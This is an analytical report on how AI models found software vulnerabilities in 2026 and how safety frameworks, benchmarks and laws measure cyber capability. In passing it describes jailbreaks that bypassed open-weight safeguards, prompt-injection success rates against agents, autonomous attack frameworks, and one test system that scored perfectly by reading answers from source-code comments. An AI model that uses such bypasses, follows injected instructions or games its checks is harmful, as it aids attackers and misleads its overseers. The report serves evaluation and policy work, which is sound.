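The developers of curl have had a worse experience than those of Firefox. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, describes it in blog posts including *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code for the project and sent Stenberg the report. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", which only the AI had confirmed.

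The curl security team spent several hours on the five findings and accepted one, as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. No sanitizer could have sorted these findings, because whether each was a vulnerability depended on what curl's developers promise users. The report's wider list of about twenty bugs contained hardly any false positives.

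Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. But he pointed out that those tools were used first, when curl had more easy bugs to find, so the number of fixes is not a fair way to compare the models.

Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could find. That may be true, but many flaws remained. The curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 fixes for the October release alone, including one for a flaw serious enough that the project moved the release to an earlier date.

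In November, the project received another batch of findings, this time from a free scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the batch listed 45 vulnerabilities and included material for reproducing them. The developers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was completely wrong. Its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

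About 91% of the scanner's findings identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Part of the gap comes from curl's rules, since the project had recently become stricter about what it calls a low-severity vulnerability. The scanner's results are still excellent if measured by reproducible bugs, but if only vulnerabilities count, it raised eight false alarms for each correct report.

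Stenberg also estimates that a memory-safe programming language would have prevented only 14 of the year's 81 vulnerabilities. Sanitizers are best at catching memory errors, so they would probably have missed many of the other 67.

The bigger burden on curl is the time people spend assessing reports. By late May, the project was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. The reports were much better than before but very long, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on them. If the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner took an hour each to assess, the developers spent nine hours for every vulnerability they accepted. Since 26 October, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), the project has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where others can help assess them.

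### Palo Alto Networks and a 30% false-positive rate

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, spent about a month scanning more than 130 of its own products with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company found 75 real vulnerabilities, when it usually finds five to ten a month. The false-positive rate averaged about 30%. If this means 30% of the reports were wrong, the company had to reject about 32 false reports to find the 75 real vulnerabilities.

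That workload is manageable, but the company worked hard to keep it so. Its product chief, Lee Klarich, said that finding the flaws took extensive human expertise and that his staff spent a "tremendous amount of time" building the scaffold. The false-positive rate varied widely with the information they gave the models, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* adds that it fell as they provided more about the products being searched.

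Palo Alto and Anthropic were looking for different kinds of flaws, so the 30% figure does not mean that Palo Alto's system was worse than Anthropic's. Many of Palo Alto's most notable findings combined several minor weaknesses into a serious one or depended on how an application was meant to work, and a sanitizer can't detect such flaws. In the company's internal tests, however, the models produced working exploits more than 70% of the time, and a working exploit is strong evidence that a flaw is real.

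Other companies also relied on people or extra checks. The networking company Cisco wrote that frontier models' claims are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless", Axios reports. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, filtered its models' findings through several stages of checks. It saw more false positives in projects in languages such as C and C++. Sanitizers work well in these languages, so a search that runs the code has a considerable advantage there over one that only reads it.

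All these companies had frontier models, and a weaker model would probably produce a larger share of false reports.

### The rise in published vulnerabilities

If AI systems are finding many more flaws, more should appear in the public catalogue of CVEs. Epoch AI counted the CVEs rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, and Epoch AI expected the count to keep growing as delayed records appeared.

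The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with the model. OpenAI added to this spending through its own programme, Daybreak. If the organisations had put 3.6 times as much effort into searching with their old tools, and found the same number of flaws per unit of effort as before, May's count would have been the same. In practice they would probably have needed even more effort, since each new flaw tends to be harder to find than the last.

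A count of CVEs also depends on what people decide to publish. Palo Alto Networks reported 75 vulnerabilities, but CIO Dive says that it disclosed 26 CVEs in its first set of advisories after the search, compared with the usual five or so. The company's output rose at least sevenfold if measured in vulnerabilities, but about fivefold if measured in CVEs. Curl's stricter definition would lower its count even if its code and the searches stayed the same.

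Researchers would need to run older and newer models over the same code with the same budget to tell how much of the increase came from better models and how much from greater effort. Epoch AI had no such comparison for these organisations. The increase is therefore good evidence that AI-assisted searching finds many serious flaws, but it is weak evidence of how much the newest model added. Evidence that spending was the main cause would support the view that cheaper models could have found many of the same flaws.

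### Evidence of use by attackers

There is little public evidence that attackers are using small or open-weight models with automatic checks, but much better evidence that they use AI of some kind.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described attackers as moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of AI. According to The Next Web, the report included the first zero-day exploit that Google believes somebody developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about. Google based its belief on features of the code, including an invented severity score and textbook-style explanations. A criminal group had planned to use the exploit against many targets, but Google discovered the flaw first and worked with the developer to fix it.

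Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google did not identify the model used, though Google thought it was not Gemini. The case therefore can't show whether a small model was good enough.

*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that state-backed groups and criminals are increasingly using AI, including frameworks in which several agents work together. One such framework turned flaws into working attacks by itself. This shows that attackers now have systems as well as chatbots, but a capable framework may still run on a frontier model. Heelan mentions an earlier case in which a Chinese hacking team used Anthropic's service to organise attacks, so that group at least was not relying on a weak model.

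Experiments give a better idea of what attackers could do with models they can download. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested the open-weight GLM 5.3 on Firefox flaws whose fixes were in the public code but had not yet reached users. The model compromised six recent releases of the browser using about $1,000 of computing.

That is a striking result for a model that anyone can run, but it is only limited evidence about weak models. The published fixes gave the model a large clue about where the flaws were. GLM 5.3 is also far from weak, since its developer, Z.ai, claims that it comes close to the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

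Attackers may not need much skill. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a journalist with no coding experience describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a plugin for the website software WordPress. The plugin was used on more than 40,000 sites. He found the flaw in six hours and reported it. Free models can be strong, so his experience is better evidence about how much skill a user needs than about how strong the model must be.

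The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attackers don't work this way. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with an AI company. Investigators may recover a working exploit but are unlikely to see the many failed attempts that preceded it.

### Repairing what a search finds

Defenders can run the same checks on the same software and repair the flaws they find. Once users install a repair, no attacker can use that flaw against them. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models with fuzzers. People once feared fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but defenders now use them routinely. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage during the transition.

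The AI Cyber Challenge has led to many repairs outside the competition. DARPA offered the finalists further prizes for securing important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and SQLite. Their systems are open source and, according to the same report, much cheaper to run than the leading companies' products.

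Checking a repair is harder than checking a flaw. A crash proves that a memory error exists, but a good repair has to stop the error and leave everything else working. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple repair agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the competition's planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Of the repairs that passed every automatic test, human reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other.

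Some of the rejected repairs hid the crash without fixing its cause, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The two agents cost about $340 to run, and the manual review took two person-weeks. An attacker with a working exploit does not need to do a comparable review.

Defenders also have to get repairs to users. Eleven of the bugs from Anthropic's November scan of curl were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. The Firefox experiment showed that publishing a fix can help attackers for a while, because the changed code points to the flaw before most users have the new version.

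## What published safety policies and evaluations measure

Security fixes often reach users late, so a developer that restricts access to a capable model may give defenders time to catch up. AI companies mostly set their own rules for when to restrict access. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish these rules in a safety framework, and the system card for each new model reports what the company tested. Laws in the European Union and California require some of this work.

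### Cyber thresholds in the three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. The second is that the model, given only a broad goal, can devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

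Both conditions refer to a model, but a model needs tools to meet either one, so in practice the threshold applies to a model with tools. OpenAI writes in its summary that Astra meets the threshold "with the right tools and access". Neither condition specifies a scaffold, budget or success rate, so it is unclear whether a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts "can" build an exploit.

The High threshold, which covers automated operations and automated discovery and exploitation of flaws, is partly based on outcomes because the model must remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. Whether it does depends on what attackers could already do without the model.

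Google DeepMind's threshold is the one most clearly defined by outcomes. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. No benchmark measures that directly, so an evaluator has to estimate who would use the model, what they would build around it and how much damage they could have done without it. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that starts with early-warning tests and ends with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

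Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added a further set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new levels an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement, with little external accountability. That reliance matters more for a threshold about expected harm than for one about a specific task, because outsiders have less to check.

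Anthropic's May 2025 policy, by contrast, set no formal threshold for cyber capability and treated it as a subject for further study. The company has revised the policy several times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, makes Risk Reports central and sets rules for their publication and external review.

Anthropic's recent system cards discuss cyber results separately from biological and alignment risks, and rely heavily on comparisons between models. In the card for Opus 5, for example, Anthropic places the model above Opus 4.8 and below Mythos 5 in cyber capability. It gives Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, with one relaxation for work on source code. Such comparisons require the same tests and similar budgets, but not a fixed line between safe and dangerous.

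Products that use the same model can also have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A test of the underlying model therefore can't show how much help an ordinary Fable user would get with an attack.

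### Cheaper models above the thresholds

In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI treated all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High under its cyber thresholds. Sol and Terra, the two stronger models, could find vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits, but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves.

By November, OpenAI had concluded that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the Critical threshold, although Sol is the cheaper model (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that informed this assessment from those included only for information.

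These decisions show that a low-priced model does not necessarily fall below a threshold. They are weaker evidence for the threshold claim, which is about what a verifier adds to a small model. The cheaper GPT models come from a leading developer and may simply be very capable for their price.

A company may also put a model in a higher category because it is unsure of the model's capability. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a group of testers at first. OpenAI did not reach a firm conclusion about Astra's capability until the system card.

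### How OpenAI and Anthropic count attempts

OpenAI assessed Astra's cyber capability with six automated tests, trials supervised by its own experts, and outside testing by Irregular. For several biology tests, the Astra system card gives a threshold score that would suggest dangerous capability, based partly on a survey of 14 external experts. It gives no threshold for the six automated cyber tests, so the decision that Astra had reached Critical was a judgement about the evidence as a whole.

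The table compares the settings of some of the cyber tests that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in September 2026.

| Test | Model | Attempts and limits | Check available during the attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, run by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Results of five attempts per flaw combined | Vulnerable and repaired versions to compare | 100% |
| ExploitBench, run by Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 410 runs on 41 flaws, each counted separately | As above | 54% |
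| ExploitGym, run by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | A limit on tokens but not on time | A secret string, but not the AI judge's verdict | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench, run by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Best of four attempts | The program itself, which the agent can probe | 99.2% |
| Firefox, run by Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | Five attempts at each of 50 types of crash, each counted separately | Whether the secret has been copied | 98% |

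Much of the gap between Astra's 100% and Mythos 5.1's 54% on ExploitBench could come from how successes are counted. If Mythos 5.1 had a 54% chance of building a full exploit on every flaw, its chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.46⁵, or about 98%. The true figure would be lower because some flaws are harder than others. OpenAI's scale also gives credit for partial progress. The scores therefore do not show that Astra is nearly twice as good.

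Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds fits an attacker who can reset the target and try again, while the single-attempt success rate fits one who gets only one try. A system card that gives both figures lets readers see how much the repetition helped.

OpenAI reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. The benchmark has 262 compiled programs, derived from 19 that its developers wrote privately so that no model could have seen them in training. A model has to meet six objectives to solve a task. OpenAI reports success with one attempt and with four, and the token count for four attempts includes the failed ones. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks using about a quarter as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 68.7%.

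### Where the scores stop

If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do. AISI's experiments with larger token budgets showed how much this can matter. An evaluator can address this by publishing the score at many budgets, so readers can see whether it has leveled off.

OpenAI plots its ExploitGym results against the number of output tokens and reports that Astra's advantage over Sol is especially large when solutions are short. A bigger token budget may therefore help Sol narrow the gap, whereas in AISI's tests larger budgets mostly favoured newer models. But Sol's final score was still lower than Astra's.

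By contrast, Astra's score was perfect on ExploitBench and nearly perfect on SRE-Bench, so these results can't show how much a larger budget, a better scaffold or more attempts would add.

OpenAI also ran long trials on real, widely used software in a laboratory. Its experts watched the model for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas, point to a promising part of the code or stop the model from following a dead end. The company notes that a human usually guides the agent in this kind of research. The restriction suits a threshold that requires a model to work without human help, but the trials may understate what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

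### Outside tests of the same models

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The table compares the success rates of Astra and its predecessor.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, so Irregular's labels may not match what is difficult for a model. Neither model solved an elite challenge, and most medium and hard ones also remained unsolved. OpenAI nevertheless classed Astra as Critical, so a model can reach the company's highest cyber level while failing the hardest outside tests.

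On CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Irregular also reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 narrower tasks at least once. This figure again depends on repeated attempts, so it is not comparable with the averages.

In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a new simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's earlier network had a route for the agent to follow. Zero Energy's designers worked through the likely threats, reviewed the security and did not build in a route. AISI reports that both Astra models solved it. This test is more realistic than a prepared series of steps because nobody knew beforehand that a route existed.

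AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test and warns that the results don't describe the public versions. This is a sensible way to measure underlying capability, because a threshold for deciding whether a model needs safeguards shouldn't rely only on tests with those safeguards already in place.

### Changes since 2025

In 2025, OpenAI relied much more on capture-the-flag puzzles. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the two tests it had used to assess High capability, its internal capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench, because its models were scoring too close to the maximum.

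The replacement tests use real software flaws, and some require more than recovering a string. They are far better at distinguishing between frontier models. But a test that is too easy for Astra may still be informative about a small model, which might score 20% with one attempt and 80% with fifty. Companies that drop their easier tests lose a simple way to measure how much repeated attempts and checking can improve their cheaper models' results.

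The number of attempts behind the published scores has not grown in the same way. OpenAI allowed o3 and o4-mini twelve attempts in the 2025 scores that Wei and colleagues recorded. The newer tests combine five attempts on ExploitBench and four on SRE-Bench. Anthropic, however, has increased its runs per flaw on ExploitBench, from three for each version of the test earlier in 2026 to ten in the 410 runs of Mythos 5.1.

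All of these numbers are small compared with the dozens of attempts that an attacker with a resettable target could make on a budget like Wei and colleagues'. OpenAI's newer tests focus more on long attempts with many tokens, which suit strong models, than on large numbers of separate attempts, which may help weaker models more. The tests are therefore better designed to measure the most capable models than to test the claim about small ones.

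### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and to assess and reduce that risk. General-purpose models are those that can do many kinds of task. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

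OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the Code. OpenAI keeps its *Preparedness Framework* separate, partly because some of the company's practices go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI, not the EU, therefore set the High and Critical cyber thresholds.

The safety and security chapter of the Code lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The chapter's description of this risk includes automating the discovery of vulnerabilities and the building of exploits. Under the chapter, companies define risk tiers by a model's capabilities, though they may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk itself.

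The chapter calls for signatories to use elicitation techniques at least as good as the state of the art. Examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, and adjusting the scaffold, the tools or the computing used during a test. Elicitation must at least match what realistic attackers could manage. It must also match how people are likely to use the model, including the scaffolds and tools they already use with similar models.

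The chapter also requires evaluation teams to have enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It doesn't set a minimum number of attempts or tokens, or use the word "verifier". Still, a company that expects attackers to use a sanitizer and hundreds of attempts would find it hard to argue that a single unaided attempt matches the attackers' abilities. The vague wording won't become outdated as scaffolds improve, but two companies could follow the Code in good faith and publish scores that can't be compared with each other.

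### The 10²⁵ presumption and small models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" that create systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as additions or multiplications). The developer must notify the European Commission, but may argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

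A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as

6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the one Wei and colleagues improved, would need about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, well under half of the 10²⁵ limit. It would reach the limit at about 52 trillion tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula counts only the active ones, so GPT-OSS-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters, would reach the limit at about 460 trillion tokens. These estimates leave out later stages of training, which also count, but small models will usually fall far below the limit.

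Some large models also fall below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek R1 is based, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its developer reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The presumption is based on the compute used to train a model, not the compute a user needs to run it. A thousand attempts with a verifier therefore don't bring a model closer to the 10²⁵ threshold, and a better scaffold doesn't either unless the developer also trains the model further.

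Fine-tuning by somebody else seldom changes this. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 32-billion-parameter example, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip performs at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Even if Wei and colleagues had used their whole budget, eight hours on one H100, for further training, they would have performed less than 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is less than one forty-thousandth of that threshold.

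But the Commission can still apply the stricter rules to a model below 10²⁵ if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act's criteria include the model's benchmark results, its level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission could therefore consider a small model's unusually good performance with tools, though somebody would first have to run the tests and show it the results.

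### Official guidance and state law in the US

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models and publishes voluntary guidance. NIST's 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results.

A test by CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, shows why such reports should include the number of attempts. In January 2025, the institute tested how often hidden instructions in a document or web page could take over an AI agent. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt, and 80% when the testers repeated each attack 25 times. The institute recommended testing with several attempts because attackers can often repeat an attack easily. The experiment tested attacks on AI agents, but the same reasoning applies to attacks by them.

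California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law requires them to publish promises like OpenAI's but lets them decide most of the content, including where the thresholds lie.

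The law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as well as the original training. A developer must also publish a new report before it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. Large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so a company could decide that a powerful new scaffold counts. But the threshold, like the European one, covers only training. An attacker who downloads a small model and adds a verifier, a scaffold and a large budget for attempts stays far below it.

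## Whether danger thresholds should apply to the model or to the whole system

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computing when a model is run could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as one above it. It also notes that many ways of using extra computing stop helping after a while, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a growing view among researchers that training thresholds are useful for initial screening but can't replace other regulation. Regulators and developers therefore also have to measure what a model can do and decide which tools, checks and budget it should have during the test.

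### The case for testing systems

People use a model through a scaffold, so a test without one may not reflect what they can do with the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that safety scores from direct use of a model did not carry over to the same model inside a scaffold. It recommends evaluating the model, prompt and scaffold together.

Ability scores also vary with the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software-engineering benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. The same model would therefore have fallen below a 50% threshold with the first scaffold and above it with the second. On another benchmark, changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to nearly 48 percentage points.

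Riegler and colleagues argue that a developer's evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. The result depends on the developer's prompts, scaffold and budget, and someone with a better scaffold or more computing power may get more from the same model. They want developers to publish their scores as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions.

The problem is worst for open-weight models. If someone invents a better scaffold for a closed model, the company that runs it can still add safeguards or withdraw access. AISI notes that this is no longer possible once the weights are public. Safeguards built into the model offer limited protection. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of the open-weight GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They published this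 for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Riegler and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should do their elicitation testing before release.

### Nine flaws with the full system and none without it

Riegler and colleagues also measured how much of one system's success came from its model. They tested a model with only 1.2 billion parameters on a C program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws. The full system combined several copies of the model with the researchers' hand-written test inputs, AddressSanitizer, and a program that searched the code for suspicious patterns. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

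The researchers then removed the pattern search, the handwritten inputs and a step that corrected the labels on the findings. AddressSanitizer could still confirm a crash, but the model never produced an input that triggered any of the nine flaws. Some of its inputs contained placeholder text or commands that broke off halfway. It did point to two of the nine flawed lines when it read the code. In this run, a good verifier didn't help because the model produced no crash for it to confirm. The run was short, though, and many more attempts might have triggered a flaw.

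In the full system, conventional tools accounted for seven of the nine flaws, through the pattern search and the handwritten inputs, with AddressSanitizer confirming the crashes. The model received credit for one, which another part of the system had also found. The researchers had revised the system five times against the same nine flaws, so they don't treat its perfect score as evidence of how it would perform on other software. One early version got a perfect score only because it read the answers from comments in the source code.

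Both sides of the debate can cite this experiment. Testing the model alone would not have revealed that the system worked, but an evaluator who applied a threshold to the system's score could have restricted a model that contributed almost nothing.

### Too many scaffolds to test

No evaluator can try every scaffold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance. It suggests that evaluators put about as much effort into elicitation as a motivated bad actor would, but doesn't say how much that is.

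Testing even a few combinations of models and scaffolds takes many attempts. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compared three models in four scaffolds on six benchmarks, with four attempts at each task, or 35,472 attempts in all. A fifth scaffold would have added another 8,868.

Wei and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which the evaluator fixes the attacker's computing budget instead of the scaffold and looks for the best improvement that budget allows. The budget can cover computing used during an attack and computing used beforehand to improve the agent, which may help against many targets. The evaluator may still miss the best improvement, but can at least state how much effort went into the search.

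Different scaffolds also make results hard to compare. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes this problem in developers' capture-the-flag tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that when an evaluation covers only a few scaffolds, adding even an unlimited number of similar tasks would make its ranking of models only slightly more reliable.

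In some fields the scaffold has little effect on the success rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that a coding model's success rate varied by at most eight percentage points between scaffolds, and all but the largest difference could have been due to chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task varied up to 40-fold. In a test with a tight token limit, a model using the most wasteful scaffold would run out of tokens first and look less able. Evaluators therefore need to describe the scaffold even when it makes little difference to the score.

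### Credit for the expert's work

If an expert builds a scaffold that performs most of the task, it seems wrong to call the model dangerous. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their experiments partly because such help makes it unclear whether the model or the help created the risk.

Some people take this as an argument for restricting the strongest models and worrying less about systems. Most attackers could not build a scaffold as good as the one that found nine flaws, so they could do very little without a frontier model. Riegler and colleagues reply that policy on AI attacks is mainly about state-backed groups and organised criminals, who have the skills, and that anyone can copy a scaffold once somebody publishes it.

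The point about copying is the more convincing one. A group that could build that system could also run its conventional parts without the model, so testing the model would reveal little about the danger from that group. But once an expert publishes a scaffold, people who could not have built it themselves can use it, so evaluators should include it in their tests, whoever deserves the credit for the results.

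It is less clear who should have to do this testing. Riegler and colleagues think it should be whoever assembles the scaffold, because that person controls the system and can foresee what it will do. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI. Someone who builds a scaffold around an open-weight model and only uses it in-house may be none of these. By contrast, EU law already makes manufacturers of ordinary software products responsible for the security of the whole product, including any open-source components.

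The proposed duty would apply to people who publish or rely on capability scores, such as evaluators, companies that build products on a model, and buyers. Attackers would ignore it, so Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions on models remain necessary.

### What the model adds to existing tools

Restricting a model does not protect anyone if a fuzzer can find the same flaws. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the risk a technology adds compared with some baseline. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) applies the idea by counting only threats that frontier AI creates or amplifies beyond traditional methods of attack. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test whether a model does tasks such as finding unknown flaws significantly better than other available resources, but acknowledges that companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant".

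An evaluator can measure how much the model contributes by running the same system with the model removed or replaced by an older one. In DARPA's competition, for example, only the 22 planted flaws that the teams found and an ordinary fuzzer missed would count towards the danger of their AI systems.

A dispute over a baseline arose in June 2026, when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government restored access about three weeks later, after CAISI had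 tested the safeguards.

Anthropic then proposed a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra help from experts. Because the scaffolds are equivalent, better surrounding software alone can't produce a high score.

The weakness of this approach is that the baseline keeps rising. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk grows unnoticed because each company compares its model with the latest alternatives. Suppose a policy requires safeguards for any model that finds at least 20% more flaws than the best one already available, and each new model finds 10% more. After ten releases, attackers can find 2.6 times as many flaws, but the policy has never required safeguards. Open-weight releases also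 raise the baseline on Anthropic's scale for scoring jailbreaks. Anyone can now download GLM-5.3, so a jailbreak that only enables what GLM-5.3 can already do would score 0.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a fixed baseline instead. It first estimates the risk from attacks with no significant use of AI, then how much AI adds to that risk. These estimates will get harder as more attackers use AI, because there will be fewer recent attacks without it to learn from. But a regulator still needs a fixed baseline to know whether the total risk has become too high, as well as a comparison with current tools to know whether restricting one more model would help.

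Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that no capability score measures risk, because risk also depends on how often attackers would use the capability and how much harm they would do. They point out that reports of phishing to the FBI did not rise notably in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, although language models could already write convincing phishing emails. They say this is probably because writing the emails was not what had been holding attackers back. The example predates the heavier use of AI by attackers that Google reported in 2026, but the general point still holds for scores of systems as much as for scores of models.

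### How the test budget can decide the verdict

AISI gives an illustration of a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and on 30% with 50 million. Suppose a policy requires safeguards at 20%. To see where the model crosses that line, assume that success rises in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, as AISI roughly found on its own security tasks. With a budget of B million tokens, the success rate in percent is then

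5 + 25 × log(B / 2) / log(25).

Each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 percentage points.

| Token budget | Success rate | Safeguards required at 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | No |
| 5 million | 12% | No |
| 10 million | 17.5% | No |
| 14 million | 20% | Yes |
| 20 million | 23% | Yes |
| 50 million | 30% | Yes |

The model crosses the 20% success threshold at just under 14 million tokens. A company that tests it with 10 million tokens and one that tests it with 20 million would reach opposite conclusions, even though both measured correctly. The threshold therefore means little unless it specifies a token budget.

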